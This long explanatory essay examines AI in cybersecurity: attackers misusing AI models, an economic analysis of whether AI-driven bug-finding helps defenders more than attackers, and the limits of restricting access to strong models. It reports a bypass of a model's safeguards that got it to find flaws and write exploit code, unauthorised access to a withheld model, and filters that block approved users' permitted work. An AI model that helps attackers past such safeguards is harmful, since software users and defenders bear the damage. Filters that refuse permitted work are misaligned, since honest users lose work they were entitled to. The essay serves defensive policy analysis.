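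Attackers who use a monitored model can also hide. The French-speaking activist used stolen access keys, so the traffic looked like it came from legitimate customers. Others split their work across several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that malicious activity is seldom limited to one platform, so each provider may see only part of it.

The attackers who get caught may be unusually careless. Google learned of the automated exploit system because its operator had left a server exposed. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model when they could build their own, and suspected that they wanted to be noticed. A simpler possibility is that other state groups use their own models and American AI companies never see them.

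Published cases can also make AI seem more important than it is. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable ones it found, so readers can't use them to estimate how often models carry out most of an attack. A provider sees what an attacker asked its model to do, but may not see the attacker's other tools or whether stolen passwords worked. In 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how Claude was used, but suggested its findings probably applied to other leading models too.

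The companies that publish these reports also have products and services to sell. Google offers threat intelligence and help after break-ins, and Anthropic's 2025 report recommends that security teams use AI for defence. This gives the companies a reason to choose dramatic cases, though it doesn't make their findings false. Government alerts don't always confirm those findings independently, since the FBI's alert relies partly on research by private companies.

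Reports can easily present attempted attacks as successes. CyberScoop's article said that the 2025 spies had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, although Anthropic had confirmed only a handful of break-ins. The FBI's alert of 13 November said that an ARTEX attack had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers of a backup service. The version of the alert that JC Post published six days later in *FBI warning* (2026) said that the attack had led only to "attempted sign-ins". Markovic reports that defenders now also have to deal with a flood of AI-written exploits that don't work.

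Counting the tools doesn't show how much criminals use them. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) counts 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, some of which belong to researchers and legitimate testers. A second FBI notice, from 5 December, named no victims and gave no number of incidents. CISA says it has responded to incidents at federal, state and local bodies and at operators of critical infrastructure. Records from such investigations could show which break-ins succeeded because of a model, but victims have little reason to publish them.

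## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Searching for vulnerabilities is a clear case of *dual use*, meaning that it can serve both protection and attack, because attackers and defenders do the same work until they find a flaw. Someone who discovers that Pixmill, the invented picture library, mishandles long captions can write either a fix or an exploit. When Anthropic introduced its tool Claude Code Security, it acknowledged that the abilities that help defenders find and fix flaws could also help attackers exploit them.

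Attackers and defenders may not gain equally from large language models. Attackers can exploit a flaw only until a defender fixes it, and that fix can help everybody. But an attacker may need only one flaw that works, and a fix protects people only once they install it.

### The argument for defenders

Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* quotes Bobby Holley, the chief technology officer of Firefox: "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." This hope depends on four premises:

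1. Software has few enough flaws that fixing some leaves noticeably fewer for attackers.
2. Defenders find the flaws before attackers do.
3. Software makers fix the flaws that defenders find.
4. Users install the fixes.

Small failures at each step of finding, fixing and patching flaws compound. If defenders find 80% of a program's flaws before attackers do, its makers fix 80% of those, and a typical user installs 80% of the fixes, that user is protected from only about 51% of the flaws (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

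Holley's product, Firefox, is close to the best case for defenders. Mozilla searches the code itself, has a paid staff to fix what it finds, and sends updates to users automatically. Few software makers can do all three.

### Are there too many flaws to matter?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla (2004) looked for evidence that years of finding and patching flaws had improved software. The data could not rule out that people kept finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for long periods. Rescorla argued that if the supply of flaws isn't shrinking, there is no reason to believe that disclosing them reduces the total cost of break-ins.

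The doubt comes down to how often attackers would find the same flaws as defenders. Suppose a program starts with *N* flaws and defenders fix *d* of them. If an attacker's search would have turned up one of the original flaws at random, the chance that defenders have already removed it is

*d* / *N*

If defenders fix 40 flaws, the chance that they have fixed any given one is 80% in a program that had 50 flaws, but only 0.4% in a program that had 10,000. In the second program, the fixes do little to hinder an attacker and may even help, because each fix reveals where a flaw was, and the attacker can use that flaw against people who have not updated yet.

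In a later message, Rescorla pointed out that if a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw and tells nobody, there is no reason to expect break-ins. Attackers have to find the flaw themselves or learn of it from somebody's disclosure. Publishing a flaw that no attacker would have found can therefore leave users worse off.

In a reply also titled *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Simon (2004) objected that in practice different people often find the same flaws. Rescorla answered that this was an open question and needed more study. Seifried (2004), in *Paper announcement*, objected instead that attackers will look for flaws whatever defenders decide. That is surely true, but it doesn't answer Rescorla, since attackers may search hard and find different flaws from the ones defenders find.

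Evidence from AI searches supports both sides. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic found with Claude Code. It had been in Linux since 2003, and nobody else is known to have found it, though a spy who did would have kept it secret. The three models in Echo's test also rarely found the same flaws. But Linus Torvalds says many people now report the same Linux bugs, and others had patched at least 18 of Anthropic's findings before the company reported them.

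Language models probably weaken one of Rescorla's two reasons for doubt. When finding an old flaw took an expert months of work, leaving it alone was often fairly safe. Now anyone with a good model might find it, so it is more useful to remove it before someone else does. His other reason remains, because nobody knows how many flaws Linux or Windows contains.

### Thirteen companies with a head start

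In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London used the launch to study what happens when defenders get a strong model first. Mosk compared 13 large American organisations in the project, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic's terms had barred the Chinese firms from its models since 2025, so none of them could join later.

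The method, *difference-in-differences*, compares how much each group changed between the six months before the launch and the six months after. It can separate the effect of the model from anything that changed both groups equally, but not from anything else that changed only one of them.

The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more flaws per firm each month over an earlier average of 29. High-impact flaws increased about two and a half times. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as those a crash or a test input can reveal. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests the firms were not clearing out old reports. Flaws credited to a firm's own staff rose from about four a month to 32.

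In one of several checks, Mosk tested a pretend launch date a year earlier and found no effect, which suggests that the increase was not just a long-running trend. The size of the effect is less certain. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by only about 40%, and the statistical evidence was weaker. That comparison stops in May because Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Glasswing in June without naming them. Oracle's monthly disclosures then jumped from 67 to more than 700, but outsiders can't tell whether Oracle had Mythos Preview or used something else.

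Some of the increase also began before the launch. After Mosk accounted for the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February, the increase associated with Mythos Preview fell to roughly 60%. The Chinese firms also had AI tools, so the study measures the value of a better model rather than the value of having AI at all.

Finding twice as many flaws could have overwhelmed the people who fix them. To test this, Mosk used reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' findings to software makers and records when it sent each one. Glasswing firms took no longer to fix these flaws than before, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package free software, also passed on fixes as quickly as before, taking a median of one day.

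These figures cover only flaws that the firms had fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month, a rate at which publishing 10,000 would take about 21 months. Some of the 10,000 may be false alarms, but there could still be a growing backlog of undisclosed flaws, which the study doesn't count.

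Many independent researchers earn bug bounties by searching large companies' code for flaws. Staff at Glasswing firms now had a better tool for the same search, Mythos Preview. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China, and were no less likely to stay active. Companies without Mythos Preview may therefore have benefited from researchers who moved to their code.

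Researchers who had concentrated on Glasswing code reported only about one fewer flaw per person there every two years, and Mosk warns that part of the decline may have started before the launch. Meanwhile, total outside reports to Glasswing firms roughly tripled, mostly because of people with no credited finds in 2024. Some of these newcomers may have used publicly available models.

### The same fourteen attacks

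Relative to the Chinese firms, the share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. This result is the most likely to make headlines, and readers could easily mistake it for a two-thirds fall in attacks.

Suppose a company discloses 1,000 flaws in a year and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4%. The next year it has a better model and discloses 2,500 flaws, and attackers again exploit 14. The share exploited has fallen by 60%, to 0.56%, even though attackers exploited just as many flaws.

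Something like this seems to have happened. Mosk reports that both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Mosk attributes the lower share to "dilution" by flaws that attackers were not using, and calls even the fall in the share suggestive rather than established. The two comparison groups also give different results for different time windows:

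| Outcome for Glasswing firms | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large firms outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Share exploited within one month | Down about two thirds from 1.4% | No clear change |
| Share exploited within three months | No clear change | Down about two thirds from 1.9% |
| Share already exploited when disclosed | Down about 70% | Down about 60% |
| Number of flaws exploited | Too few Chinese cases for a reliable estimate | No clear change |

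The fall in the share of flaws that were already under attack when disclosed (zero-days) is also less impressive than it looks. Companies discover many zero-days by detecting an attack, whereas models find flaws by reading code, so adding thousands of flaws found by models lowers the share of zero-days almost automatically. The number of zero-days did not clearly change. With only about four a month, even a large fall would be hard to detect in so short a time, and attackers had probably developed exploits for many of them before the launch.

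According to the paper's abstract, AI helped defenders fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them", which suggests that it prevented attacks. The body of the paper shows only that attackers weren't using the extra flaws, not that they would have found them later. Whether they would have is Rescorla's question, which six months of data can't settle.

Still, the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not clearly rise, which is good news for defenders. Disclosure shows attackers where to look, so many more disclosures could have led to many more attacks. The extra flaws scored about as high as earlier ones on a standard system for predicting exploitation, and the number with public exploit code rose by roughly two thirds. Mosk's estimates rule out a doubling in exploited flaws, though not a moderate increase or decrease. They also cover a period when attackers had no access to Mythos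 Preview. The result may not last once attackers have models that can turn a patch into an exploit within hours.

### Found but not fixed

Mosk mostly studied rich companies repairing their own products. Many of Anthropic's other findings went to open-source projects, some of which depend on a few volunteers. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) tracked these findings about five months after the launch. Of 26,153 findings, 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public ledger, and only 202, or 0.8% of the total, were marked there as fixed. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* had counted 27 fixed in June.

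The 0.8% figure makes maintainers look slower than they were. Most of the 26,153 were unconfirmed candidates, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Anthropic's dashboard also gave a higher number of fixes at the time, 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two. It is fairer to compare fixes with reports that maintainers had received. The May figures come from Anthropic and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and the November figures from Anthropic's dashboard:

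| Date in 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Fixed | Share fixed | Reported but not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6.1% | 1,499 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12.4% | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that were fixed doubled, while the number waiting for a fix tripled. Some of the November reports were only days old, so the share may rise further, but maintainers had not replied to 1,452 of them.

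The queue may be less dangerous than its length suggests. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers know how people use their software, but they may also be reluctant to rate their own mistakes as critical.

Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, argues that such queues are now the main problem in software security. Sistany, an independent researcher, wants companies to measure *remediation coverage*, the share of confirmed flaws that they have fixed before they release a product:

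coverage = flaws fixed / flaws identified

If a company finds 100 flaws and fixes 60, it knowingly ships the other 40. If a better model then helps it find 500 and it fixes 120, the share it fixes falls from 60% to 24%, and it knowingly ships 380.

The company in this example has still removed twice as many flaws as before. The 380 were in the product whether or not anyone knew about them, and Sistany accepts that knowing about a flaw doesn't change the technical danger, so low coverage doesn't prove that users are less safe. Sistany also accepts that a company could improve its score by searching less, and wants every figure published with a description of the search.

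Sistany gives better reasons to worry about the flaws that remain. Companies tend to fix the easy ones first. The hard ones are often mistakes in the basic design, such as one service trusting another when it shouldn't, and these can be very useful to attackers. Some easily fixed flaws can be valuable to attackers too, such as a memory error in code that opens files from strangers. A list of confirmed, unfixed flaws is also worth stealing, because it saves a thief the work of searching. Customers, unlike the company, don't know about these flaws, so they can't take them into account when choosing a product.

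The law gives only limited help. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, but not flaws they have merely found and decided to leave for later. The Act's requirements for handling and fixing vulnerabilities begin in December 2027.

AI can also write patches, so repair might catch up. Sistany cites research systems that produce plausible patches for more than 80% of the flaws in some benchmarks. But "plausible" usually means that the patch stops the original proof of concept and passes the existing tests, and the benchmarks use flaws that somebody has already located and described. Maintainers must also check that a fix doesn't break anything else, adapt it to older versions and schedule a release. Sistany believes that these steps take more work than writing the patch, but knows of no published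 breakdown of the work that would settle this.

### Fixed but not installed

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) has the best figures on whether organisations install fixes. In 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% in 2024. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*, the data come from more than 13,000 organisations, and the median organisation had 16 such flaws to patch, up from 11. Sistany cites Verizon figures showing that organisations left 16% of the flaws untouched, up from 12% the year before.

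Flaws on this list should be the easiest to persuade people to fix, because attackers are already exploiting them and each has a known remedy. The data end in 2025, before Mythos Preview arrived, so it can't have caused organisations to fall behind.

Defenders seem to be working at least as hard as before, but their backlog is growing. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes data that the security company Qualys supplied for the Verizon report. The number of cases where Qualys detected a flaw listed by CISA rose by 78% in a year, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. Organisations closed more cases than ever, and the median time from detection to closure stayed at nine days. That median covers only closed cases, so it can hold steady while the backlog grows. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of cases were still open, up from 27%.

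Abbasi concludes that no increase in staff or tools can close the gap and that repair has to become automatic. Qualys sells products for this purpose, so it benefits from that conclusion, but the figures show that hard work alone was not enough in 2025. If AI adds many more flaws to the same queue, organisations will need to choose better which flaws to fix or install updates with less human effort.

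CISA's June order prioritises flaws and lets US agencies leave those in the lowest tier until the next major upgrade of the system, with no fixed date. Sistany thinks CISA is right, since agencies would ignore an order to fix everything at once. But the order ranks flaws partly by how likely attackers are to find and use them, and the danger is that better models could make those judgements out of date.

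### Hospitals, small projects and old devices

A company such as Google can search its code with the best models, pay people to check the results, and send a fix to most users within days. For such a company, all the premises after the first are at least plausible. But a volunteer who maintains a small library may have neither the time to read a hundred reports nor any way to make people update.

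A hospital's office computers can receive automatic updates from Microsoft while an old scanner in the same building runs software that nobody has changed in years. Better bug-finding also can't prevent most of the attacks that hospitals face. In Verizon's data, 20% of healthcare breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, compared with 31% across all industries. Other attackers used fake messages or stolen passwords, and staff mistakes caused many breaches without any attacker.

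Small businesses have similar trouble. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report* quotes Verizon's finding that 38% of the victims had their credentials stolen and 29% had unpatched flaws in edge devices, the equipment that connects a private network to the internet. A small firm may not know that its router needs an update, even if the manufacturer released a fix months ago.

Cheap models may also remove a protection that neglected software used to have. Sistany takes this argument from the computer scientist Adam Chlipala. Skilled attackers had limited time and spent it where the rewards were highest, so most software was safe mainly because it was not worth attacking. That protection disappears if a model can examine an obscure hospital program for a few dollars. The argument about costs is convincing, but there is little public evidence so far that attackers have turned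 to obscure software on a large scale. The attackers described in Anthropic's September report mostly used familiar methods.

### Removing code instead of repairing it

Another way to reduce the number of usable flaws is *attack surface reduction*, which means removing or switching off code that an attacker could reach and that its owner doesn't need. *Recent Kernel exploits, attack surface reduction, example IPSEC* (Link, 2026) quotes a May 2026 message to a security mailing list in which Hanno Böck argued for it. Linux distributions commonly install most or all of the kernel's optional parts and load them automatically, so people can be exposed to flaws in features they never use. Böck's example was IPsec, a system for encrypting network traffic, which many machines have but don't need.

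Switching off a feature protects against every flaw that depends on it, including those nobody has found. Rescorla's doubt about the density of flaws doesn't apply here, because the protection works however many flaws the unused code contains. The owner also doesn't have to wait for a patch. For instance, the remote Linux exploit that Anthropic presented in October worked only on servers that used a particular networking feature.

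It is hard to know which features people need. A distribution that switches off IPsec by default will break some companies' connections, and a hospital may not know which features an old machine depends on. Sometimes it is easier to cut off access to code than to remove it, for example by disconnecting a device from the public internet. CISA's June order rewards this by giving agencies more time to fix flaws on machines that outsiders can't reach.

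Sistany recommends using mathematical proofs to rule out a whole class of flaw in code that has to stay. A team decides to do this once, instead of repeatedly deciding which flaws to fix before a deadline. But a team under pressure may weaken the rules that a proof starts from until the proof succeeds.

### The next few years and the long run

In the short run, attackers have a good chance of gaining more against organisations that update slowly. Many old flaws are coming to light at once, and every published fix can help attackers target machines that don't have it. Defenders with early access have a head start, but GLM-5.3 appeared only about five months after Mythos Preview. That is long enough to update a browser several times, but it does little for an organisation that never installs the fixes.

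The long run depends on whether defenders remove flaws faster than programmers create them:

flaws next year = flaws this year + new flaws − flaws removed

Defenders can search code before anyone else sees it, an advantage attackers can't copy. If a company finds a flaw before release, its customers need no patch and attackers have none to study. Defenders could well gain more when a company searches its new software thoroughly. Mosk cautions that once attackers have comparable models, the outcome will depend on the two sides' relative abilities.

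Searching for vulnerabilities before release does not protect software that people already use. Chlipala treats old systems as a challenge for later work, but Sistany expects them to account for most of the danger. Sistany estimates that the move to safer software will take about a decade, and attackers can exploit old systems in the meantime.

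## Restricting access to the most capable models

Defenders can use a strong model before attackers do only if its developer controls access. Developers have four main ways to do this and often combine them.

### Ways to restrict a model

*Withholding* means the company doesn't release the model at all. Outside attackers can't misuse it unless they steal it, but outside defenders have to use older models. Under *trusted access*, the company lets people or organisations use the model after checking who they are and what they want it for.

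A company can also release a model to everybody with safeguards. It may train the model to refuse dangerous requests. It may also add *filters*, separate AI systems that block requests and answers that look harmful. But a filter has little information beyond the conversation, which often doesn't reveal whether a request is legitimate. Trusted access helps because the company knows who is asking.

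Filters and identity checks work only when the company runs the model on computers it controls. Some companies publish their models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads these can run the model privately. A company that plans to publish weights can remove material about attacks from the training data, so the model learns less about hacking.

The Chinese company Moonshot removed some of the hacking ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that anyone can now download. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement (9.5 of 57.5 percentage points). That makes sense if hacking ability comes mostly from general programming skill, as Anthropic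 reported of Claude Mythos Preview. Moonshot probably could not have removed much more of the ability without making the model worse at programming.

### Project Glasswing from April to October

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave access to the members of Project Glasswing. The launch partners were Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud division, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

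Anthropic's terms already barred Chinese firms, and the New York Times reported that the company turned down a request from a member of a Chinese think tank. Many other organisations were eligible in principle but were not on the list and had to wait. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes two months of lobbying by organisations that wanted access.

Bloomberg reported that on the day Mythos Preview was announced, a few members of a private chat group started using it without being granted access, helped by information from a data breach at another company. If they could do this so quickly, a foreign intelligence service might well manage it too.

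In early June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. When Fable's filters detect a risky request about cybersecurity, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered its filters, including sessions with requests about biology and chemistry.

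Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories, from "prohibited" to "benign". Its filters should block requests to attack power grids or write exploits, and allow requests to repair known flaws. Searching for flaws falls in between. Anthropic wants to stop Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, but let it find the rest because defenders need that work done. The boundary should therefore move as other models improve. Anthropic also set the filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

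### The June order

Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals from using them, wherever they lived, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

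The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the downloadable Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

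Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). DW reported that OpenAI had also received a request to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That limit had ended by August, when XBOW used a public GPT-5.6 model against Chrome.

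Anthropic objected that no company can make a model's safeguards perfect, so a government that recalled models over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases. This is a good argument against the order. But Anthropic had been saying since April that a model like Mythos would be dangerous without strong safeguards, so officials had reason to worry when someone bypassed them. They also had no agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was.

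Anthropic and its partners have since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for rating bypasses. The score depends partly on how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, and a bypass that adds nothing scores 0. A bypass that made a model reveal a well-known flaw from 2021 would have scored high before anyone else knew about it, but would score 0 today because ordinary scanners detect the flaw.

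### Vetting by application

In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced wider access and $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers. In September the newer Mythos 5.1 was still only for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). On 6 October Anthropic opened applications for three tiers of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

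| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious programs, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

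All three tiers include the Mythos models and ban extortion and the mass destruction of data, but their safeguards differ. Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized tier with the US government, and aims to decide on Defense tier applications within two days. An independent researcher or volunteer maintainer can now apply with an identity document and a description of their work, whereas in April only about 50 organisations had access. Keeping Mythos from honest researchers would have achieved less by October, because anyone could download GLM-5.3 by then.

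OpenAI had a vetting scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, before Glasswing began. In April, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reported that OpenAI planned to release a model similar to Mythos Preview only to a small set of companies through this scheme. By June, OpenAI was vetting both individual researchers and organisations. Anthropic started with partners it had picked itself and took applications later. The two companies now take much the same approach, selling a filtered model to the public and giving vetted users more freedom. OpenAI's limits on Astra's most advanced hacking abilities follow the same pattern.

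### Is the ability in the model?

The argument for restriction is that a company can keep a dangerous ability from attackers by limiting who can use the model. If attackers have nothing as good for several months, defenders can use the model in the meantime to find and fix flaws, leaving fewer to exploit when similar models become available to everyone.

This argument fails if the ability comes mostly from the harness, because attackers can build a harness around any model they can get. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, which Fort wrote for the security company AISLE, makes this case. AISLE's researchers isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised in April and gave it to eight small, cheap models. All eight, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, recognised the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw. They did much worse on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. One model explained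 it fully and another came close, but a third described the code as "robust".

Fort concludes that the advantage in AI security lies in the system around the model. AISLE sells such a system and Anthropic sells a model, and each company attributes the value to its own product.

The test also left out the hardest part of the search, which is finding the suspicious code within a whole program. The small models were given one suspicious piece of code and an explanation of what it did, while Mythos Preview had started from whole programs. Fort says the test doesn't show that small models could find and exploit the flaw by themselves.

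False alarms also matter far more in a whole program than in a short extract. After an outsider raised this point, AISLE tested six of the models on the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. All six had recognised the flaw every time in the original code, but they also reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code, and only one model was right every time.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and ten of them contain flaws. A model that catches all ten but also wrongly flags two thirds of the others would produce about 6,670 reports, of which one in 667 would be real. Repaired code looks a lot like flawed code, so the model would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code. But even at a rate of 5%, there would be about 50 false reports for every real one.

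A harness can test these reports and discard most of them, which is Fort's main point. AISLE's follow-up, *System Over Model*, reports that small models found the FreeBSD flaw without anyone first selecting the code, and that they found new FreeBSD flaws that maintainers confirmed. It reports only candidate flaws in OpenBSD.

Other attempts to find the same flaws have given conflicting results. The security company Semgrep gave several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files containing the two flaws and asked them to look for vulnerabilities, but none found either flaw. The Decoder reports that when another company, Vidoc, tested models on the OpenBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 found it in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none. The difference between Opus 4.6's results in the two tests suggests that the testers' setup mattered a great deal, and its lead over GPT-5.4 in Vidoc's test suggests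 that the model mattered too.

Niels Provos, who had added the faulty code to OpenBSD in 1998, also got a public model to find the flaw, but Provos knew where to look and had to guide the model through part of the confirmation. Later searches, described on the APNIC Blog, are better evidence because Provos's system used commercially available models to find new flaws in widely used open-source projects. The downloadable GLM 5.1 found one that was 18 years old. A search cost roughly $30 to $150. Provos thinks that the harness matters most but concedes that model quality still counts, and a smaller model couldn't run the system.

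Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, tried to separate the model's contribution from the system's by using a very small model and varying what surrounded it. They planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines. With the full system, the search found all nine. Without the system's hand-built parts, the same model triggered none of them, though it pointed to two of the faulty lines. The team had adjusted the system to these nine flaws over five versions, and conventional tools did nearly all the work. The experiment is therefore a good warning against crediting a model with everything its harness does, but it gives no reason to think a tiny model could replace Mythos Preview.

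In the AgentFlow study, success on a set of computer tasks ranged from 20% to 80% when researchers changed the harness but kept the model the same. Their system also used a downloadable model to find ten previously unknown flaws in a real browser, two of which allowed an escape from the sandbox. The search was expensive, using 192 specialised processors for a week.

Tests that change the model but keep the same harness suggest the opposite, at least for exploits. In the Windows tests by Xiao and colleagues, for instance, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits and Opus 4.8 did not. Fort doesn't dispute this difference. When AISLE asked its small models to plan an exploit for the FreeBSD flaw, none proposed the method Mythos Preview used, and nobody ran the alternatives they did propose.

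Withholding Mythos Preview probably did little to stop skilled attackers from finding flaws, since a good harness and a public model could already do much of that work. It had a better chance of slowing exploit development. Few outsiders could run the model in April to check, which made the dispute harder to settle and very likely added to the publicity.

### How long the head start lasted

In April, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for dangerous abilities, told Axios that other companies would have models similar to Mythos Preview in 6 to 18 months. For some abilities, they needed less than a month. Riegler and colleagues point out that on 30 April the UK's AI Security Institute reported a score of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on its expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was far behind at writing exploits. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview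 took full control using 16 to 18 of the 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5 did so using one or two.

The head start lasts until attackers can get an equally good model that nobody controls, so a competitor's model doesn't end it if the competitor also has filters and checks its customers. GLM-5.3 came out about five months after Mythos Preview, slightly sooner than Graham's lower estimate.

Restricting access to Mythos still makes some sense after GLM-5.3 appeared, because the Mythos models have improved too. But each new restriction withholds only the capabilities that the best closed model has beyond the best freely available one.

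### Who gets to use it

Mosk found that Glasswing's members disclosed about twice as many flaws as before, relative to Chinese firms. But Anthropic had chosen the first members, and most of the largest ones were American.

People without access also benefited when Glasswing members repaired shared software. A Linux fix protects a bank in Lagos as well as one in New York, if both install it. But the bank in Lagos also runs its own programs, which no Glasswing member would search for flaws. Restriction is hardest on organisations that write much of their own software and have no influential contacts in California. After European banks failed to get access, the French company Mistral began developing its own model.

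The June order widened the gap in access between countries. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, while Anthropic was still negotiating over partners abroad. A government that depends on a foreign company for its defensive tools now has good reason to fear losing them suddenly. This is likely to encourage countries to build or support their own models, which would shorten future head starts.

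Filters similarly put honest users at a disadvantage to dishonest ones. When Provos wanted an exploit to prove how serious a flaw was, the model refused to finish it. An attacker with an unrestricted downloadable model would not face that refusal. Trusted access partly remedies this, though Anthropic warns that the safeguards may still block approved users from doing permitted work.

### How long should a company wait?

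*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the release of a new model as a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory first chooses whether to release the model to the other two at once, give it to the defender some weeks early, or keep it from both. The defender and the attacker then race over the same flaws.

Each round of the race lasts a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and release it, after which users take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or can wait and work backwards from the released patch. A better model raises the chance of completing a step in any given week. If the weekly chance of completing step *i* is *κ*ᵢ, the average time for all the steps is

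weeks = Σ (1 / *κ*ᵢ)

For example, the paper gives an attacker who has Mythos Preview a 31% chance each week of finding the flaw and a 26% chance of writing the exploit. That comes to 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The same formula gives these averages for a single flaw, leaving out attacks that start from the patch. Anyone without Mythos Preview uses Opus 4.6:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker's exploit is ready after | Defender's patch is out after |
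|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both sides get the new model, both work faster, but the attacker's lead grows from about a week and a half to three weeks. If only the defender has it, the patch comes out first. Landolt and colleagues therefore conclude that defenders benefit from having a better model than attackers and gain little when both sides' models improve. The result is also an argument against withholding a model from everyone, because that leaves defenders slightly behind.

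The laboratory wants to limit the defender's losses but incurs a penalty for each week of delay. In the full game, its best choice was a head start of 24 weeks, which reduced attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 per round compared with a public release. Across many repeat calculations with different estimates of the models' abilities, some head start was best in 80% to 95% of cases.

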